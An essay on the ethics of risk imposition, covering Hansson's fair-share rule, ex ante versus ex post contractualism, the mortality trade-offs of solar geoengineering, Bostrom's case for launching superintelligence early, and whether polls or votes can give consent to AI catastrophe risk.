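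Paying the victims afterwards is difficult because often nobody can tell who they are. On average three of the 100 will die, and one of those three would have died without the system. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About fifteen of them get the disease, but about ten would have had it anyway, and no doctor can tell which five cases the chemical caused. A chemical that raised the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5% would cause just as many cases, but nobody could distinguish the rise from chance. So the town would do better to pay all 100 in advance for the risk.

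### A fair share in a system of risks

Hansson objects to adding up benefits and harms across different people at all. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. Many people who disagree would at least want him to volunteer.

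Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what can override it. Taken strictly, the right would forbid almost everything, since even driving to work slightly endangers strangers. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid it: ignoring risks below some threshold, or letting people infringe the right if they pay compensation. Both have difficulties. Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, notes that if stealing a single pin violates someone's rights, there is no obvious place to set a threshold.

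Hansson reaches his own rule by testing simpler ones. A rule that allows any risk outweighed by a benefit to somebody would not protect the repairman. Requiring that the benefit go to the person exposed is too strict, because it would forbid a stranger's car journey that endangers her and does her no good. But she may gain from an arrangement in which everyone may drive and everyone accepts the danger. People can also exchange different risks. She may live near a polluting factory whose products she never buys, while other people live with the pollution from a factory whose products she uses.

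This suggests allowing a person to be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. But that would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson adds that the system must be equitable, so that everyone exposed gets a fair share of the advantages.

Suppose the town must decide on ten safety systems like the first, each for a separate danger. If a different group of 100 people bears the extra risk each time, everyone's chance of dying from one of the ten dangers falls from about 17% to 11%. If the same 100 people bear it every time, their chance rises from about 10% to 26%, while everyone else's falls from 18% to 10%. The expected number of deaths is nearly the same in both cases, but Hansson's rule would allow the first arrangement and forbid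 the second.

The rule is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as part of the system. A government could tell the 100 that they bear the extra danger in exchange for roads, hospitals and other benefits. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, proposes the stricter rule that regulators should permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Under this rule, the town would have to protect the 100 or make up for their extra risk before switching the system on. The European experts on automated cars applied a similar idea to categories of road users.

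### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a theory associated mainly with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. People may object only on their own behalf, and nobody may add up small objections to outweigh a large one. A contractualist would save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache. But most harm comes from risks, and contractualists disagree about how strongly someone can object to a risk.

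In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view, on which the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects beforehand. A complaint about a 0.1% risk of death is a thousandth as strong as one about certain death. On the ex post view, its strength depends on how things turn out. If someone is going to die, that person has a full-strength complaint even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

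Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference using one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names everyone knows.

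The ex ante view favours Vaccine 2. If death scores 0, full health scores 10 and life with a paralysed leg scores 8, Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to each child and Vaccine 1 only 8. Every parent thinking only of their own child would choose Vaccine 2. The ex post view favours Vaccine 1, because Vaccine 2 would almost certainly kill somebody and no child loses as much from a paralysed leg as from death.

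The ex post answer seems too cautious, and not only for vaccines. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) notes that ex post objections make it difficult to justify the risks of most public policy. A large enough road network will kill someone however carefully engineers design it. The simple ex post view has a different problem in the town. People will die with or without the safety system, so the strongest complaint on each side is a death, and a theory that doesn't add complaints together gives us no reason to prefer 12 deaths to 19.

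The ex ante view makes too much depend on what people know. If everyone knows who lives beside the equipment, each of those 100 people can object to an extra two percentage points of risk. That objection outweighs the one-point reduction each of the other 900 would get, so on this view the town should reject the system. But if nobody yet knows who will live there, everyone's risk falls from 1.9% to 1.2%, and the system is in everyone's interest. The expected number of deaths with the system is the same in both cases. A developer could therefore make a project look fair by deliberately not finding out whom it will harm.

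Rüger presses this objection with a story about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either fire at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or fire at the 25 strong ones, leaving those hostages permanently disfigured but with lives that still score 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, you should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are slightly better with the single fatal shot, at about 9.6 against 9.5, so that shot is preferable on Frick's view. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a difference. Frick's reasonable answer is that the hostages themselves might choose the single shot if they didn't know who was where. But this answer works only if their ignorance is genuine, not arranged by the villain to get their agreement.

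Some philosophers have tried to combine the two views or repair one of them. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of by what people know, so that a developer would gain nothing from ignorance. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. But Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists can't regulate risk without making the trade-offs between people that they set out to avoid.

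They also disagree about what victims are owed after an accident. If Vaccine 2 was the best choice for every child beforehand, the parents of a child who died seem to have no complaint under the ex ante view. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the view therefore can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. In the town too, it would be mean to give the unlucky ones nothing, even if all 1,000 people agreed to the system before learning where they would live.

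### If everyone could die but only a few would profit

Most of these theories aim to protect an unlucky minority, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no majority to benefit from it. A technology with a 5% chance of killing everyone gives each person the same chance of dying as one that is certain to kill a random 5% of people, so the simple ex ante view treats the two alike. But the second would kill 400 million people for the benefit of the survivors. The first would kill either everyone or no one, so nobody would benefit from other people's deaths, but it could end humanity.

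Even a risk of extinction doesn't affect everyone equally. In the invented example, launching the technology puts people with few years left in more danger and makes the young safer. A newborn gains about twice as much safety as someone with fifteen years left loses, so the ex ante view favours the newborn, who would have the stronger complaint if the society refused to launch it.

Suppose the technology did not reduce background risk and only made its owners rich. By the American figures, a 1% risk of death is as bad as losing more than a year's income. If people elsewhere value safety as highly relative to their incomes, compensating everyone for a 5% risk would cost more than five years of world output. Hansson's rule would forbid the launch, since most people would bear the risk without benefiting.

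The owners also couldn't defend their gamble by saying that luck evens out. Hansson accepts that it tends to over many small decisions, which is why it makes sense to judge car safety rules by expected deaths. But he points out that nothing could even out a nuclear war. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. This principle would rule out the owners' gamble, but a strict version would also rule out a protective technology with a tiny chance of causing extinction.

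A harder case is a technology that lowers everyone's risk but sends nearly all the wealth it creates to a few people. Everyone else is like the working class in Hansson's unequal society, better off than without the system but without a fair share of its benefits. Read literally, his rule would forbid a technology that made everyone safer. That can't be right if the only alternative leaves the worst off in greater danger. It makes more sense to read the rule as allowing developers to launch the technology only if they share the gains. Governments would need to settle the terms before the launch, because the owners would have much less reason to negotiate afterward.

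### Who would live and die under solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would probably help some people and harm others, as the town's safety system does. In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) estimated how many deaths from heat and cold geoengineering would prevent and cause. They used a climate model to compare a world with doubled carbon dioxide to the same world with slightly dimmer sunlight. They then used data on temperature and deaths from 40 countries to estimate deaths in more than 24,000 regions, assuming that people in 2080 would be richer and used to their climate.

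In a world 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, they found that 1°C of cooling would prevent over 400,000 deaths a year, but the 90% range runs from 1.2 million extra deaths to 2.7 million fewer. On average, the death rate would fall for 65% of people and rise for 35%. Hot regions would generally gain, while in many cold regions the cooling would cause more deaths from cold than it prevented from heat. Yearly deaths would fall by 4 per 100,000 people in Delhi and rise by 14 per 100,000 in Boston, though they could instead rise in Delhi or fall in Boston.

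The central estimate is that someone in Boston would face an extra risk of about 1 in 7,000 a year, which is above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. If we compared only these two cities, the cooling would be unacceptable on the ex ante view, because each person in Boston would lose more than each person in Delhi would gain. Total deaths in the two cities would still fall, because Delhi has many more people.

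But Boston's complaint is weaker than the 100 townspeople's. The largest benefits would go to the poorest regions, and the losers would mostly live in rich ones that can afford better heating and insulation. Rich countries have also gained a lot from burning fossil fuels. If the system of risk-taking includes the emissions as well as the cooling, it has probably benefited Boston overall.

The particles that would reflect the sunlight would also worsen air pollution and deplete the ozone layer, causing an estimated 26,000 extra deaths a year for each degree of cooling. The central estimate of the benefit is about 13 times as large, but the effects of temperature are so uncertain that the chance that the benefit exceeds these harms is only 61%.

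The results also depend on how and when people cool the planet. The main model dims the sun evenly and doesn't simulate the particles. Harding and colleagues also used a second model, which simulates releasing particles at four latitudes to avoid cooling the tropics too much. In that model, the cooling prevents only 0.1 deaths per 100,000 in the 2050s. With the direct harms included, it causes slightly more deaths than it prevents in the 2040s but prevents 8 per 100,000 by the end of the century.

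Per degree of cooling, geoengineering appeared to prevent at least as many deaths as cutting emissions, though it can't undo the other lasting damage that emissions do. The comparison leaves out harvests, the danger of war over who controls the climate, and the rapid warming that would follow if the cooling suddenly stopped. Georgia Tech, where Harding works, noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists objects to the technology on environmental and ethical grounds. Harding and colleagues themselves warn that a favourable comparison of risks "cannot serve as a sufficient justification" for using it.

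### Should the worst off get superintelligence sooner?

Bostrom argues that concern for the worst off is a reason to launch superintelligence earlier. People who are old or ill can't wait long for a safer launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose if it fails. In his basic timing model, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to launch when the risk has fallen to about 13%. Someone with five years left should be willing to launch at about 65%. If the risk starts at 50%, the person with 60 years left would prefer to wait about 13 years, by which time the other would almost certainly be dead.

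Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom infers that a prioritarian should favour introducing the technology earlier than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally would. He argues that people in poor countries also have less time to wait, because although their populations are young, their lives are short enough that they have fewer years left on average.

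The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If having lived only a few years so far counts as a misfortune, children get extra weight, and they benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects this view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the child has no stronger claim to the dose just for being younger.

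The main exception he considers is the "full cup" view, on which a life is complete at about seventy and more years add little. Old people would then gain much less from an early launch, while a failed one could deprive the young of the years they need for a complete life. The young would also get the extra weight, because old people would already have had their share. The best launch date would therefore be considerably later.

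Bostrom doesn't accept this view. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show how much they would value another thousand years.

A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the worst off will get the benefits. Suppose a successful launch led to a treatment that left people with 60 years to live. In the now-or-never model, a poor person with 30 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 50%, and a rich person with 45 years left at any risk below 25%. This supports Bostrom. But if the poor person had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment, their limit would fall to about 9%, while the rich person's would stay at 25%, giving the rich person more reason to hurry.

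Under the model, if the treatment gave 1,400 years of life, even a one-in-ten chance of getting it would be worth an 82% risk to the poor person. The objection matters most if the benefits are modest or access is very unlikely. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves such questions outside his paper. Yet when a critic asked about ordinary research on ageing, he answered that expensive treatments might not reach enough people. He may well expect superintelligence to make treatment cheap, but an argument that appeals to the interests of the poor needs some reason to think they will get the treatment.

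### Who could agree on everyone's behalf?

Whether a gamble is good for people is a separate question from whether anyone may take it for them. Even a brilliant investor may not bet a stranger's savings without asking. When Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", he was complaining about the danger, but the word "our" suggests he also objected to the companies risking other people's lives. Tom's Hardware reported that Evan Hubinger assured the public that Anthropic was "trying its best". That is relevant to how large the danger is, but it doesn't explain what gives the company the right to impose it.

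Requiring everyone's actual consent would be unworkable, because any one of eight billion people could stop the launch. Hansson points out that the same requirement would let anyone veto their neighbours' driving or coal fires, so people would end up blocking each other.

Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Hansson replies that there is no single rule for taking risks that everyone would follow. Scharding (2021) similarly argues in *Contractualism and risk preferences* that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds contractualists propose, because people can understand the odds equally well and still differ in how much they dislike risk.

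Hypothetical consent can matter when asking is impossible, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient the way she would have wanted. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* helps explain why by distinguishing the concern that what happens to people should fit with what they care about from the concern that they should have the final say. A developer who correctly guesses what the public would want may satisfy the first concern but not the second. Most adults, unlike the unconscious patient, can be asked, so guessing is a poor substitute for asking them.

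A majority vote avoids the individual veto, but it can be unfair. If the townspeople voted on the safety system according to their own interests, it would pass by 900 votes to 100, and the 100 would have the same complaint as before. A majority vote is more convincing when the majority shares the danger, as it would with extinction. The vote would also have to include people in other countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and their government can license a company to operate but can't consent for the other 96%. An international agreement would be better, but many governments that might sign it don't answer to their own people.

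A supporter of the technology can object that refusing it also lacks consent, since people with incurable diseases haven't agreed to wait. This is a good reason to give them a say and to count the harm that delay does to them. But patients don't normally have a right to a cure that endangers everyone else, so their lack of consent to waiting doesn't entitle a company to go ahead.

### What polls can show about consent

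The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". On this view, even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would need the public's approval. The statement doesn't specify which public has to approve, or how to measure its support.

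Current polls suggest that the American public is far from agreeing to the risk. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

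These results are strong evidence against a company's claim that the public wants it to hurry, but weaker evidence about what the public would accept. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want superintelligence in twenty years, and a patient can be very worried about an operation and still choose to have it. Neither question covers what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or what they would want in return.

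A more useful poll would describe a choice, such as whether to accept a 5% chance that everyone dies this year if success would nearly halve the total risk over the century. It could then change the odds, add a cure for cancer to the benefits, or offer the option of waiting ten years. Researchers have asked similar questions about self-driving cars and traffic risk. The answers would still depend on the wording, and many people struggle to compare a 1% risk with a 0.1% one. Respondents would also need to know how much experts disagree about the odds, because people who accept a risk they were told is 1% haven't agreed to a risk of 10%.

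A favourable poll would not amount to permission either. Respondents usually answer in a few seconds, without hearing opposing arguments, and they can't attach conditions or change their minds later. A legislature could approve a launch only if the developer passed outside tests and shared the benefits, and could withdraw its approval if the estimated risk rose. It could also protect a minority, which a poll can only count. Legislators can learn from polls when they disagree with voters, but American polls cover only American adults, who make up about 3% of the people a global catastrophe could kill.
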